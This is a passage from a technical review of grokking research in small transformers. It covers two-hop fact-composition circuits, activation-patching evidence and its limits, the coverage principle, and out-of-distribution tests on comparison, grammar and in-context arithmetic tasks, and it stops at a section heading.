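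Ye and colleagues call this clustering necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. When they trained the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, ID cohesion settled early while Test-II accuracy was still climbing, presumably because the network had not yet learned the second hop. The same happened with three-hop questions. These results are good evidence that clustering is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary rests on cohesion and accuracy rising together, so it needs an experiment that changes the states directly.

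### Replacing a state with another for the same entity

Zhang and colleagues took a two-hop training question and replaced its layer 5 state in the r1 column with one from a different atomic fact that leads to the same entity. In "Barack, wife, born in", for example, they would replace the state for "Barack, wife" with the one for "Malia, mother". If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be 1964.

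A network that ignored the state would also pass this test, so they added two controls. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the network needs it. They also replaced the second relation's state with one from a question with a different answer, in case the original state already contained 1964.

Early in training, the replacement usually failed. Success with states from ID facts rose at about the same time as Test-II accuracy, and success with states from OOD facts rose later, together with Test-OI accuracy. The replacement test is stronger evidence than the cosine scores because it tests whether the upper layers treat two states as the same entity, regardless of their cosine similarity. Ye and colleagues' patch complements this test by showing that substituting a different entity changes the answer predictably.

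### Shortcuts and misleading patches

A model can answer new two-hop questions correctly without taking two steps. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a one-layer model on single facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The model, which adds up one list of scores per input token, still answered two-hop questions because the first entity's list came to favour the final answer directly. In the simplest version, each first entity leads to only one final answer, which makes this link easy to learn. Accuracy fell as the number of possible answers grew.

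Patching can expose shortcuts. On an early dataset from Kohli and colleagues, a network seemed to follow chains of 60 facts, but patching showed that the last few relations had most of the effect on the answer. Cross-query patching guards against mistaking a direct link from the first entity to the answer for two-hop reasoning. "Charles" is still in the input, so such a link would keep pulling the answer towards London.

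Patches can also mislead, because they can change a network's decision without showing how it normally decides. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which shifting a hidden state by the average difference between two classes flips a decision, but only by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect them. Checking that a patched state lies close to natural ones did not help. On one of their two main tasks, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range, although this check can miss pathways whose units all stay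 within that range. The risk is probably small in the two-hop studies, which mostly insert whole states from real runs into similar questions. However, a patched grid is still a combination that no real question produced.

Patching one state at a time has another weakness. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that it can miss interactions between two parts of a network. They recommend comparing four outputs:

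interaction = Y(both replaced) − Y(only A replaced) − Y(only B replaced) + Y(neither replaced)

Y is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two answers' scores. The two-hop circuit depends on an interaction, since the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. Both states are at layer 5, so replacing one doesn't change the other. Ordinary patching already gives the outputs with neither state replaced and with each replaced alone, so the test needs only one more run, with both replaced. Zhang and colleagues' control comes close to this, because it replaces both states and checks the answer.

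### Evidence needed to claim a two-hop circuit

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on new examples. The following checklist applies these criteria to two-hop questions.

1. Test-II accuracy is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, on several seeds. This alone does not identify the circuit.
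2. The layer and column come from one set of questions and the reported results from another, including questions outside the training set.
3. Every test also covers a checkpoint at which the network has only memorised. A measurement that looks the same before and after grokking can't explain the new ability.
4. The logit lens or a trained probe finds the bridge entity in the chosen state. Treat this as a lead to follow up, and do not reject the circuit if it fails.
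5. Random noise in that state, or blocked attention from r2 to r1 in the upper layers, brings accuracy down to near guessing. The same damage to an unrelated state does not.
6. A bridge entity from another question produces the specific answer that the circuit predicts. Report how often this happens, not just how often the answer changes.
7. A state for the same entity from a different first hop leaves the answer unchanged, with the noise control alongside.
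8. Replacing the bridge entity and the second relation together gives the answer for the new pair, even though the original first entity is still in the input.
9. Accuracy holds when the average state for each bridge entity replaces the individual ones. This is a simple form of replacement circuit, and it would also show whether the clustering that the cosine scores measure is enough for the upper layers to work with.

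## Testing on facts never combined in training

Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that a network that answers nearly every question in Test-II can still fail completely on questions about other facts it has learned. They trained the network for 2 million steps, over 140 times as long as it needed to fit its training set, but its accuracy on chains of two OOD facts stayed at zero. Changing φ, the number of entities or the size of the network made no difference.

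Both facts in each of these questions were OOD, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which hop had failed. In the layer 5 hidden states, the bridge entity and the second relation were still readable with the logit lens in their usual columns, which suggested that the first hop worked and the second did not. But the upper layers cannot always use an entity that is readable this way, so finding the failed hop required testing one OOD fact at a time.

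### One OOD fact at a time

Ye and colleagues ran that test, and Zhang and colleagues repeated it on the same kind of graph. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | ID | ID | close to 100% |
| Test-OI | OOD | ID | rises later, to over 80% |
| Test-IO | ID | OOD | near zero |
| Test-OO | OOD | OOD | near zero |

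The network can learn to use an OOD fact as the first hop of a chain, although this takes much longer than learning to answer Test-II. It fails when the OOD fact is the second hop.

More training seems unlikely to help. Zhang and colleagues trained their network for 3.5 million steps in batches of 4,096, about 14 times as many examples as the 2024 network processed. A larger model does not seem to help either. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, it also reached the stage of answering Test-OI, but its accuracy there fluctuated a lot.

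The experiments also included three-hop questions, on a smaller graph of 10,000 facts with 20% of them OOD. Each hop can use an ID or an OOD fact, which gives eight combinations. Accuracy rose only on chains with no OOD fact and chains with an OOD fact in the first hop only. Chains with an OOD fact in the middle hop failed even when the last fact was ID, so the restriction applies to every hop after the first.

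### Removing facts from the second hop only

OOD facts differ from ID facts in more than position. Training uses them far less often, which might explain the failures by itself.

Ye and colleagues separated the two explanations by deleting every training question that used any of a chosen set of ID facts as its second hop. These facts still appeared on their own and as first hops, about eight times per pass through the training set. The network then failed the Test-II questions that needed them in the second hop. Its performance on other questions did not change, including those that used the same facts in the first hop.

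The result was the same when the training set contained only two-hop questions and no single facts. Rarity can't explain this result, since the chosen facts still appeared far more often than OOD facts do. The earlier finding that accuracy rises with how often a fact appears as a second hop was only a correlation, but here the experimenters changed the exposure directly.

The labels "ID" and "OOD" are therefore slightly misleading. A fact is ID by the usual definition if it appears in two-hop training questions, but the model can still fail to use it as the second hop if it has appeared only as the first. Test sets should record separately whether each fact has appeared in each position.

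### What the upper layers learn

The circuit's layout explains the asymmetry. Suppose that "Michelle, born in, 1964" is an OOD fact and the question is "Barack, wife, born in".

1. Layers 1–5 find Michelle and carry the second relation forward, as they do for any two-hop question.
2. Layers 6–8 have to look up when Michelle was born.
3. The network holds that fact only in its lower layers, which the calculation has already passed.

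Training on the single question "Michelle, born in" does not store the fact in the upper layers, where step 2 takes place. In that question, Michelle is an input token, so the lower layers can find 1964 by layer 5 and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. A second copy in the upper layers would not improve the answer, and weight decay would penalise it. Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024.

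The first hop doesn't have this problem. The "wife" column does the same calculation whether or not "born in" follows, so training on any single fact also trains a possible first hop.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account on single facts by blocking attention from the relation's column to the entity's column. Blocking it in the lower layers hurt accuracy badly, but blocking it in layers 6–8 had only a minor effect, so the network has mostly finished looking up a single fact by layer 6. The previous tests of the circuit showed the reverse pattern for two-hop questions.

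They also measured how simple the remaining calculation is. They took the hidden state in the relation's column at some layer ℓ and fitted a single matrix W to predict the final layer's state in the same column:

h_final ≈ W · h_ℓ

Zhang and colleagues then checked the prediction on held-out examples. From layer 5, it was almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions. They conclude that for single facts, the upper layers act as a linear map that turns a finished answer into the output format, but that two-hop questions need a non-linear step.

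The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from the measurement. In a two-hop question, the layer 5 state in the last column contains "born in" but nothing about Barack or Michelle, so no function of that state alone, linear or not, could predict the answer. The poor fit shows that the upper layers still have to fetch information from another column, but it is little evidence about whether the calculation is linear once they have it. Showing that they fetch information is enough for the main argument, because layers that only passed on finished answers would have no fact to look up.

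Consistent with this account, Venuto and Venuto found that presenting single facts at the position where the second hop takes place was not enough on its own for OOD facts to transfer. Transfer seems to depend on the layer at which the network looks up the fact, and changing the token position does not by itself move the lookup to a higher layer.

Such failures could also have causes other than a mismatch between layers. Lin and colleagues prove that OOD chains fail under ordinary training data in a simplified model that has uniform attention and no separate lower and upper stages of lookup. The mismatch explanation is based on the circuit found in 8-layer networks, and a network that answers by a shortcut could fail for another reason.

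### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

If the upper layers lack only the OOD facts, supplying those facts should repair the second hop. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their fully trained network. They collected the layer 5 states that represent each entity and each relation in two-hop training questions. For an OOD fact such as "Michelle, born in, 1964", they fed the states for "Michelle" and "born in" directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6–8 to output 1964. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the network's existing abilities.

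Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially after extra training that included no two-hop questions with an OOD fact. This training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run.

This is the best evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the rest of the circuit was already working and could use the new facts as soon as the upper layers had them. It does not show that the network can transfer a fact from one place to another by itself. The upper layers receive a pair of layer 5 states halfway through a two-hop question, so this training trains the second hop directly on each OOD fact, without the first hop.

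Two further experiments used the input embeddings of the facts instead of layer 5 states. In one, the researchers fed all the single facts directly into the upper half of the network in an extra stage after every epoch. In the other, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on single facts and removed those facts from ordinary training.

| Training | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|
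| Standard | over 80% | near zero | near zero |
| Single facts also fed into the upper half | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Single facts fed into each half separately | 25% | high | 15% |

Feeding single facts into the upper half repaired the second hop almost completely, but it largely destroyed the first hop's ability to use OOD facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the same facts in two forms interferes with the process that makes states for the same entity interchangeable. Separating the two forms of training restored part of the lost ability, which supports this explanation. Test-OO uses OOD facts in both hops, so accuracy on it stays low when either hop fails. Reporting only Test-IO for a proposed repair could hide this kind of damage to the first hop.

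### Measuring how much a network stores

The layer explanation implies that a network must store a fact twice to use it in both hops. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this without relying on circuit analysis. They estimated how much information networks of different sizes could hold and compared which method of answering best matched that amount.

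The data describe between 1,000 and 250,000 fictional people. Each person has 17 relations to other people, such as a mother or a boss, and four properties, such as a birth city. All of these are assigned at random, so a person listed as Bob's child need not have Bob as a parent. The questions are English sentences made from templates, such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" The training set contains ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. The networks had 250,000 to 15 million weights and usually four layers, and training typically took about 10 million steps.

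Earlier work on single facts had found that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits per weight. A random choice among V options takes log₂V bits to record. Let N be the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (4 × 10¹¹), and F the total number of bits in everyone's relations and properties. The information that a network needs then depends on how it answers two-hop questions:

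one copy of each fact, used for both hops: N·log₂N₀ + F

a separate copy for each hop: N·log₂N₀ + 2F

every two-hop answer stored separately: N·log₂N₀ + 17F

For 10,000 people, excluding the four properties, the relations take about 226 bits per person and the name about 39. At 2 bits per weight, a network would need about 1.3 million weights to store each fact once, 2.5 million to store it twice and 19 million to memorise every answer. These figures are far enough apart to distinguish the methods in principle.

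Johnston and colleagues estimated how much information each network had stored by calculating the missing information from its loss and subtracting that from the total. The results for two-hop questions fitted two copies per fact much better than either alternative. When the network wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the results fitted a single copy. This makes sense because after writing the name, the network can start the second lookup from the lowest layer.

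The measurement is fairly rough. Johnston and colleagues' networks stored only about 1.6 bits per weight even on single facts, and small networks fell well short of the expected line on two-hop questions. Results for 12-layer networks were less consistent. The match with two copies also depends on the 2-bit figure being right for these networks, so the experiment in effect tests two hypotheses at once.

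Their tests on held-out questions are more convincing. They kept every fact in the training set as a question on its own but removed two-hop questions in seven ways: by holding out certain people as the first person, certain people as the intermediate person, certain relations as the first hop, certain relations or properties as the second hop, certain facts as the first hop, certain facts as the second hop, or certain complete questions. Without written steps, the networks generalised only to the held-out complete questions and did no better than a uniform guess on the other six sets. This agrees with the result of the second-hop removal by Ye and colleagues, in a different architecture and with questions written as sentences.

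With written steps, the networks always handled facts held out of the second hop but never handled held-out first people. Results on the other sets varied between runs without a clear pattern. A network that needs only one copy of each fact can therefore still fail a shifted test, so the amount it stores does not fully predict what it can do.

In one variation, with 4 relations instead of 17, some small networks used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers separately and never learned the single facts well. They generalised to no held-out questions, although they had enough capacity for a better solution. Reducing the error on one two-hop question lowered the total loss 2.5 times as much as the same reduction on a single-fact question. The networks also probably could not learn the single facts without first getting worse at answers they had memorised.

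### Two results that disagree on the first hop

Johnston and colleagues found that networks also fail on questions whose first-hop fact was never used as a first hop in training, which conflicts with the success on Test-OI. They trained for a long time, so too little training is not an obvious explanation, but their networks were smaller and shallower, and many were close to the limit of what they could store.

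The format of the questions may matter more. In the graph data, the network must output "Michelle" in the "wife" column to answer the single question "Barack, wife", which is also where it needs "Michelle" to answer a two-hop question. In the template "What was Bob's mother?", the answer comes after the question mark, so the network can finish the lookup in the question mark's column without putting the answer in the "mother" column. Training on single facts then does much less to teach the first hop of a two-hop question.

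This would also explain why Johnston and colleagues could not find the bridge entity with trained probes. In the largest network they probed, a probe at the relation's position in the last layer had a loss of 3.81 for the bridge entity, compared with 6.47 for an uninformed guess. But probes for an arbitrary relation of the first person had nearly the same loss, 3.82. The network's states apparently held information about the first person's relations in general, without distinguishing the one in the question.

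Nobody seems to have tested the format explanation directly. A simple test would be to add a question-mark token before every answer in the graph data and see whether Test-OI still rises.

### Does success on Test-OI count?

Zhang and colleagues treat Test-OI as successful generalisation, but Ye and colleagues call the success illusory. Both groups observed the same late rise and largely agree about how it happens.

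Ye and colleagues attribute the success to the hidden state that single facts and two-hop questions share in the r1 column. ID facts appear in both during training, so the network learns a form of that state that works for both. States from OOD facts then gradually move towards the ID states for the same entity, until the upper layers can use them too. On this account, the network never learns that any single fact may serve as a first hop.

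Two experiments support this. In the first, training left out the single ID facts but kept the OOD facts and the two-hop questions, and accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. The second varied the share of ID facts. Test-OI accuracy rose when 80% of the facts were ID and 20% OOD, but not at 50/50 or 30/70, although the network learned to answer Test-II in all three cases.

The second experiment is hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues held φ constant across the three splits, but with a smaller ID group, fewer ID facts lead to or from each bridge entity, and training uses a larger share of the possible ID chains. On the standard graph, a 30% share gives 12,000 ID facts and about 72,000 ID chains. The largest possible φ is then 6, so these runs can't all have used that graph with the usual φ of 7.2. Test-OI is also the last ability to appear in the standard setting, so a longer run might have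 produced it at 50/50.

Even taken at face value, the experiments show that the success is conditional, not that it is illusory. The answers are correct, and the training set contained no two-hop questions that began with these facts. Late in training, replacing a state from an ID fact with one from an OOD fact also leaves the answer unchanged, so the network seems to use its ordinary two-hop circuit. Success on Test-II depends on the training data in similar ways, and nobody calls that illusory. But Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that the network generalises "reliably" on Test-OI, because this ability appears last and reaches only a little over 80%.

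The choice of label affects what one predicts for further tests. If the network learned a general rule for using single facts, it should still succeed with a new question format or a larger share of OOD facts. If it succeeds because of shared token positions, it should fail when single facts and two-hop questions no longer begin in the same way. The failure in the English templates points towards the second explanation, with the reservations about network size given above. It is therefore safest to count Test-OI as a real success of the circuit in one data format, and to report the format and the ID share with the score.

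The label also affects how to describe the failure. If Test-OI counts, "transformers can't combine facts they learned separately" is too broad, because each Test-OI question combines an ID fact with one that the network learned only in isolation. The narrower claim that a standard transformer can't use a fact in a later hop without having practised it there is true whether or not Test-OI counts.

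### The coverage principle

In *The Coverage Principle*, the first version of their study of pattern matching, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a general limit on what a network can learn from examples of this kind. This limit builds on the substitution described earlier, in which a network treats "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" as interchangeable because they give the same answers in training.

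They define this in three steps:

- Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them.
- The coverage of a training set is every input that one can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments, in one or more swaps.
- If a learner generalises only by such swaps, the training data do not determine its output for any input outside the coverage.

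Coverage depends only on the data. This kind of learner can succeed only with coverage, but coverage does not guarantee success. It is also stricter than the usual notion of an in-distribution test, because a random test question may have too few shared contexts to be reachable.

The basic experiment agrees with the principle but is a weak test of it. Chang and colleagues trained networks on their random tables with 50 tokens, using only combinations of the 70% of entries they had marked as seen. Accuracy stayed at 2%, the same as guessing, on questions that needed any other entry. But the training set contained no single facts, so those other entries appeared nowhere in it and no learner could have known them.

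A modified task gives better evidence. In this task, the second token affects the answer both through the bridge and directly in the second step, so two beginnings with the same bridge are interchangeable only if they also share the second token. The principle predicts that networks will struggle even on ordinary test questions, and they did. They failed to generalise fully with 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations in training, and increasing the model to 1.5 billion weights did not help much. One network reached 96% after 36,000 epochs, but it had formed separate states for each pairing of bridge and second token, as the principle suggests.

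The two-hop graph is a harder case because its training set contains every individual fact. The formal definitions cover only inputs of one fixed length, and individual facts are one token shorter than two-hop questions. The principle must therefore be extended before it applies, and the prediction depends on how it is extended.

| How to apply coverage to the graph | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
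|---|---|---|---|
| Count only two-hop questions | outside | outside | outside |
| Count single facts too, but swap only fragments of equal length | inside | outside | outside |
| Count single facts too, and allow swaps of any length | inside | inside | inside |
| Observed in standard transformers | late success | failure | failure |

The strictest version is wrong about Test-OI. The network learns to use an OOD fact as the first hop, even though no two-hop training question starts with one and the fact therefore shares no context in those questions with any other first hop.

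The middle version fits the results. "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" both give Michelle when nothing follows them, which counts as one shared context. That is enough to swap an OOD beginning for an ID one if k = 1. Having only one shared context may also explain why success on Test-OI comes late, since two ID beginnings with the same bridge share an average of 2.7 further contexts at φ = 7.2. For Test-IO, no swap of equal length produces a training question, because no training question uses the second fact in that position. Failure on Test-OI at a 50/50 split does not contradict this version, since being inside the coverage is necessary but not sufficient.

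The loosest version allows the swap that a person would make, replacing "Barack, wife" with "Michelle" and then recalling when Michelle was born. The training data support this swap well, because an ID beginning such as "Barack, wife" is followed by an average of 7.2 different relations in training, and each answer matches the one for Michelle herself. By this reading, the training set contains all the information needed for Test-IO, and coverage gives no reason for the network to fail.

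The middle version was chosen here to match the results, so its success is not independent support for the principle. It is the right version because of the architecture. A standard transformer processes "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" in the same layers, but "Michelle" is available from the start when it is an input token and only halfway through the layers when it is a bridge entity. Counting shared contexts in the data can't capture that difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained a looped transformer on the same facts, it did answer Test-IO. Chang and colleagues allow for such cases by treating the reuse of one operation at several positions as a separate route to generalisation, to which their limit does not apply.

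## Running shifted tests on comparison, grammar and arithmetic tasks

Grokked transformers fail the two-hop test but can generalise out of distribution on some other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of 8-layer network to compare two stored facts, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. Networks trained on grammar or arithmetic also pass some shifted tests, though less reliably.

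### Comparing two stored facts

The comparison data have 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, such as age. Each entity has one of 20 ordered values for each attribute, which makes 20,000 single facts. Wang and colleagues assigned the values at random and put 90% of the facts in the ID group and 10% in the OOD group. A question names an attribute and two entities, as in "age, Barack, Michelle", and the answer is "younger", "the same age" or "older". The training set contains every single fact but only comparisons between ID facts. A network that always answered "younger" would be right about 47.5% of the time.

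At φ = 7.2, the training set has 129,600 comparisons, less than 1% of those possible. The network again fitted its training set first and generalised much later. This time it learned to compare OOD facts as well as ID facts. As in the two-hop task, a higher φ made it generalise sooner.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with the logit lens and causal tracing:

1. In the attribute's column, the network prepares the three possible labels.
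2. In each entity's column, the first five layers look up that entity's value.
3. The last three layers compare the two values and select a label.

They call this a parallel circuit because both lookups happen in the same layers. Changing the first entity had no effect on the second entity's state at layer 5, so neither lookup depends on the other. Training on single facts already stores every fact, including the OOD ones, in these lower layers, so the circuit needs no second copy. By the same count as for two-hop questions, a memorising circuit stores 149,600 facts and the parallel circuit stores 20,000.

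The upper layers also receive only familiar inputs. There are 400 possible pairs of values for each attribute, so the training set covers each pair about 16 times on average. Once the lower layers have retrieved someone's age as 7, the comparison is the same whether that fact was ID or OOD. This is also why OOD facts can work in Test-OI but not in Test-IO.

The result also bears on the dispute over Test-OI, where Ye and colleagues argue that models succeed because single facts and two-hop questions begin with the same tokens. In the comparison data, a single fact gives the entity before the attribute, while a comparison gives the attribute first. OOD facts still transferred, so a shared beginning is not necessary in every task. The difference in order may explain why the values became readable only gradually during grokking, whereas the bridge entity was readable from the start.

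### Larger comparisons and sorting

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, ran a stricter version of the test by splitting the entities rather than the facts, so an OOD entity appeared in no training comparison. Wang and colleagues had split the facts, which meant that a typical entity with an OOD age still appeared in comparisons of other attributes. In this stricter version, the model had to identify which of three or more listed entities had the highest or lowest value.

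A 12-layer transformer scored 91% on questions with three out-of-distribution entities and 86% in a larger version of the task. When it had to put the entities in order, it scored only 18% with three entities and 4% with four. The ordering scores give credit for each entity in the right place, so a random ordering of three entities would average 33%.

Training coverage may explain the difference. The comparison task used values from 0 to 20, which allow about 9,000 combinations for three entities, and the training set had roughly 250,000 questions. Sorting used values from 0 to 100, which allow about a million combinations, most of which never occurred in training. But the test set contained only OOD entities, so the scores do not show whether the network had learned to sort new lists of familiar entities.

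### Inferring the missing values

Wang and colleagues also built a harder variant. They removed the OOD facts from the training set, so the network had to infer them, and added some comparisons between ID and OOD entities. Suppose that Ann is younger than Bob, Bob is 5, Carl is 9, and Carl is younger than Dora. Ann must then be younger than Dora, although the training set gives neither woman's age and never compares them. Every test question required a link through two ID entities, like Bob and Carl in this example.

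The grokked network answered 99.3% of these questions. It used the same parallel circuit, and when Wang and colleagues asked it directly for the missing values, they found that it had inferred most of them. An average OOD entity appeared in 54 training comparisons per attribute, and about one in 20 of those would be a tie that reveals its value. The network could therefore work out each value during training and look it up at test time, without searching for a proof. This task requires harder reasoning than the original, but the shift is milder because the OOD entities now appear in training comparisons.

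In 2024, the language models GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 11% and 37% on this task, where guessing gives 33%. Both models are long out of date. The small transformer also had an advantage because it had trained at length on the relevant facts, while the language models had to find them among thousands of sentences in a prompt.

### Comparing items that training never pairs

In the original task, the comparison step was always familiar. Singh (2026) tested that step itself in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*. A one-layer transformer learned the order of 10, 15 or 20 items from comparisons between neighbours only, and was then tested on every other pair. With 15 items, there were 28 training questions and 182 test questions.

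Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. Test accuracy rose later, as the items' embeddings lined up in order along a single direction. Suppose the network gives each item i a score s_i and compares two items by their scores. If it separates all neighbours by at least a margin γ, then for any two items i < j:

s_j − s_i ≥ (j − i) × γ

Every distant comparison is then correct, with a larger margin for items further apart. Singh found this pattern in the network's confidence. People and animals show the same effect when they learn an order from neighbouring pairs.

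Singh also proves that, of the solutions that keep this margin, a line with equal gaps has the smallest weights, which is why weight decay favours it. Without weight decay, the embeddings never lined up. In the trained network, however, the gaps were wider at the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal gaps. The usual training loss is a better explanation, because it keeps falling as the gaps widen. Widening a gap in the middle moves more items away from the centre, so it increases the weights more than widening one at the end.

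Both test accuracy and the line deteriorated with continued training. Singh reports results from the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, so they show the network at its best rather than at the end of training.

### Choosing between two grammatical rules

Murty and colleagues tested a shift in which two rules fit the training set but disagree on the test set. Besides the question task, they trained networks to change sentences from past to present tense. In "the keys to the cabinet", a word-order rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun (cabinet), while the correct rule uses the sentence's tree structure to find the subject (keys). A third task was to close nested brackets in arrangements that had not occurred in training.

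Murty and colleagues trained transformers of five depths on the two grammar tasks, with ten seeds per depth, for 300,000 steps. On question formation, the training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps. When accuracy on ordinary test sentences would normally have ended training, the best depth averaged below 40% on the disagreeing questions and below 50% on tense. By the end, those averages had approached 90% and 80%. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers fail these tests, and Murty and colleagues attribute much of that to stopping training too early.

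Networks of intermediate depth usually succeeded, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did, although all reached a similar training loss. At the best depth, a tree-shaped calculation also approximated the network's own most closely. The closeness of this approximation was a better indicator of success than the size of the weights, which grew during training at every depth.

### How data and seed select the rule

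Qin and colleagues repeated the question task with 50 seeds. Once the training loss had converged, every run scored 0% on the sentences where the two rules give different answers, so it was applying the word-order rule consistently. Scores rose only later, often with large swings. The 0% scores fit a switch between two general rules better than the shift from memorisation to generalisation that Murty and colleagues describe as structural grokking.

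The evidence for the tree rule comes from a second training task, in which the network repeats a statement. These statements can be centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here." The question examples cannot include such sentences, because they would reveal which rule is correct.

When Qin and colleagues removed the centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the tree rule. When all the repeated statements were centre-embedded, most seeds learned it, but replacing 1% of those statements with sentences whose clauses come at the end made seeds much less likely to do so. Results were similar on the tense task, where most seeds succeeded once centre-embedded sentences made up half of the training set.

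With mixed data, the outcome often depended on the random seed. Runs that stabilised finished near 100% or near 0% accuracy, while others kept switching between the rules. The average could therefore be 50% even if no network scored close to that. Results also depend on when researchers measure success. To compare depths, Murty and colleagues counted every seed that crossed 80% at any point, even if its accuracy later fell.

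The variety of sentence structures has a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed and varied how many different syntax trees they used:

| Distinct trees | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| 5–20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Most runs settle on the tree rule |

When trained on sentences with a single tree structure, the network applied the correct rule to sentences with the same or a similar structure, but performed at chance on very different ones. Variety also stabilised the wrong rule when 99% of the repeated statements favoured it. More variety therefore makes a network more likely to learn a general rule, but not necessarily the intended one.

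### Later tests of grammar

The conclusion can depend on how outputs are scored. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) found that a plain transformer favoured the tree rule in question formation when only part of the output was scored, but the word-order rule when the whole output was scored. Murty and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, so their figures may overstate how often the complete question was correct. The preference also varied by task. Transformers favoured the tree rule for German questions and for turning active sentences into passive ones, but the word-order rule for a version of the tense task that uses "do".

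Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in models of 35 to 130 million weights that they trained on ordinary web text. They checked whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80% earlier for sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

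This result is weaker than structural grokking because the models had not first fitted a fixed training set, and the test did not set two rules against each other. Phrases that appear word for word also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier. Muckatira and colleagues compared their split with random splits of the same size, but those do not control for word frequency.

### Learning a new arithmetic task from the prompt

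He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Each task is a function

z = ax + by (mod 29)

with its own a and b, which makes 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. The prompt contains up to 32 examples of x, y and z but never a or b. The shifted test uses tasks that were absent from training. It is fair because two suitable examples are enough to determine a and b.

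A network can succeed on the training tasks by memorising them and finding the one that matches the prompt. This works for new values of x and y but fails on a new task. He, Doshi and colleagues found two methods that do work on new tasks:

- **Ratio matching** finds an earlier example that is a multiple of the question. If (1, 2) gives 19, then (2, 4) gives 2 × 19 = 38, which is 9 modulo 29.
- **Modular regression** combines several examples. If (1, 2) gives 19 and (3, 1) gives 22, then (4, 3) gives 19 + 22 = 41, which is 12.

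Ratio matching works only if a suitable example is in the prompt. With 31 random examples, that happens for about 65% of questions. Two-layer networks relied on this method. Four-layer networks switched to modular regression when given more examples, and their answers became nearly perfect.

The number of training tasks largely determined whether a network could solve new tasks. Six-layer networks needed about 256 training tasks, or 30% of the total, and larger moduli required more. As the networks gained this ability, their accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests they had stopped relying on a memorised list.

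The threshold of 256 depends on how the tasks and batches were set up. He, Doshi and colleagues chose tasks in groups of four that shared values of a and b, included every task equally often in each batch, and gave all the tasks the same inputs. The networks did not learn without this batch arrangement. The reported thresholds also come from the best of three seeds, with training stopped early.

### Gaining an ability and losing it again

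Stopping early mattered because the six-layer network trained on 256 tasks learned to solve new tasks and then lost this ability. With 512 training tasks, it kept the ability until the end of training. Some four-layer networks also lost the ability, but not when they were trained on more tasks or more inputs per task. Two-layer networks did not lose it, probably because they had too little capacity to memorise the training tasks.

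Here the general method came first and memorisation replaced it, the reverse of the usual order in grokking. A random test may not detect this loss of generalisation, unlike late collapse in ordinary modular arithmetic, because a network that has fallen back on its memorised list of tasks can still do well on new inputs for those tasks.

He, Doshi and colleagues suggest that memorising and generalising circuits compete. Circuit efficiency could explain the reversed order if the general method is quicker to learn but memorising 256 tasks needs smaller weights. This explanation is a guess, because the evidence for competition here comes from accuracy and loss curves, not measurements of each circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same pattern in several other settings. With a moderate number of tasks, networks approached the general solution and later went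 back to memorising, while with many tasks they often kept generalising.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the arithmetic experiment with four seeds per setting. Their six-layer networks also solved new tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks, whatever share of the inputs they trained on, but only for values of x and y that had appeared in training. When both the task and the inputs were new, the networks succeeded only with the most training tasks, and success also depended on the share of inputs and the training method. A network can therefore pass two shifted tests separately but fail when both shifts occur together.

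Qchohi and Rossi also estimated how much the networks' predictions varied across plausible settings of their weights. This variation fell sharply at 256 tasks, where accuracy on new tasks rose. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it could help detect generalisation when there is no labelled test set.

### Why some shifts succeed

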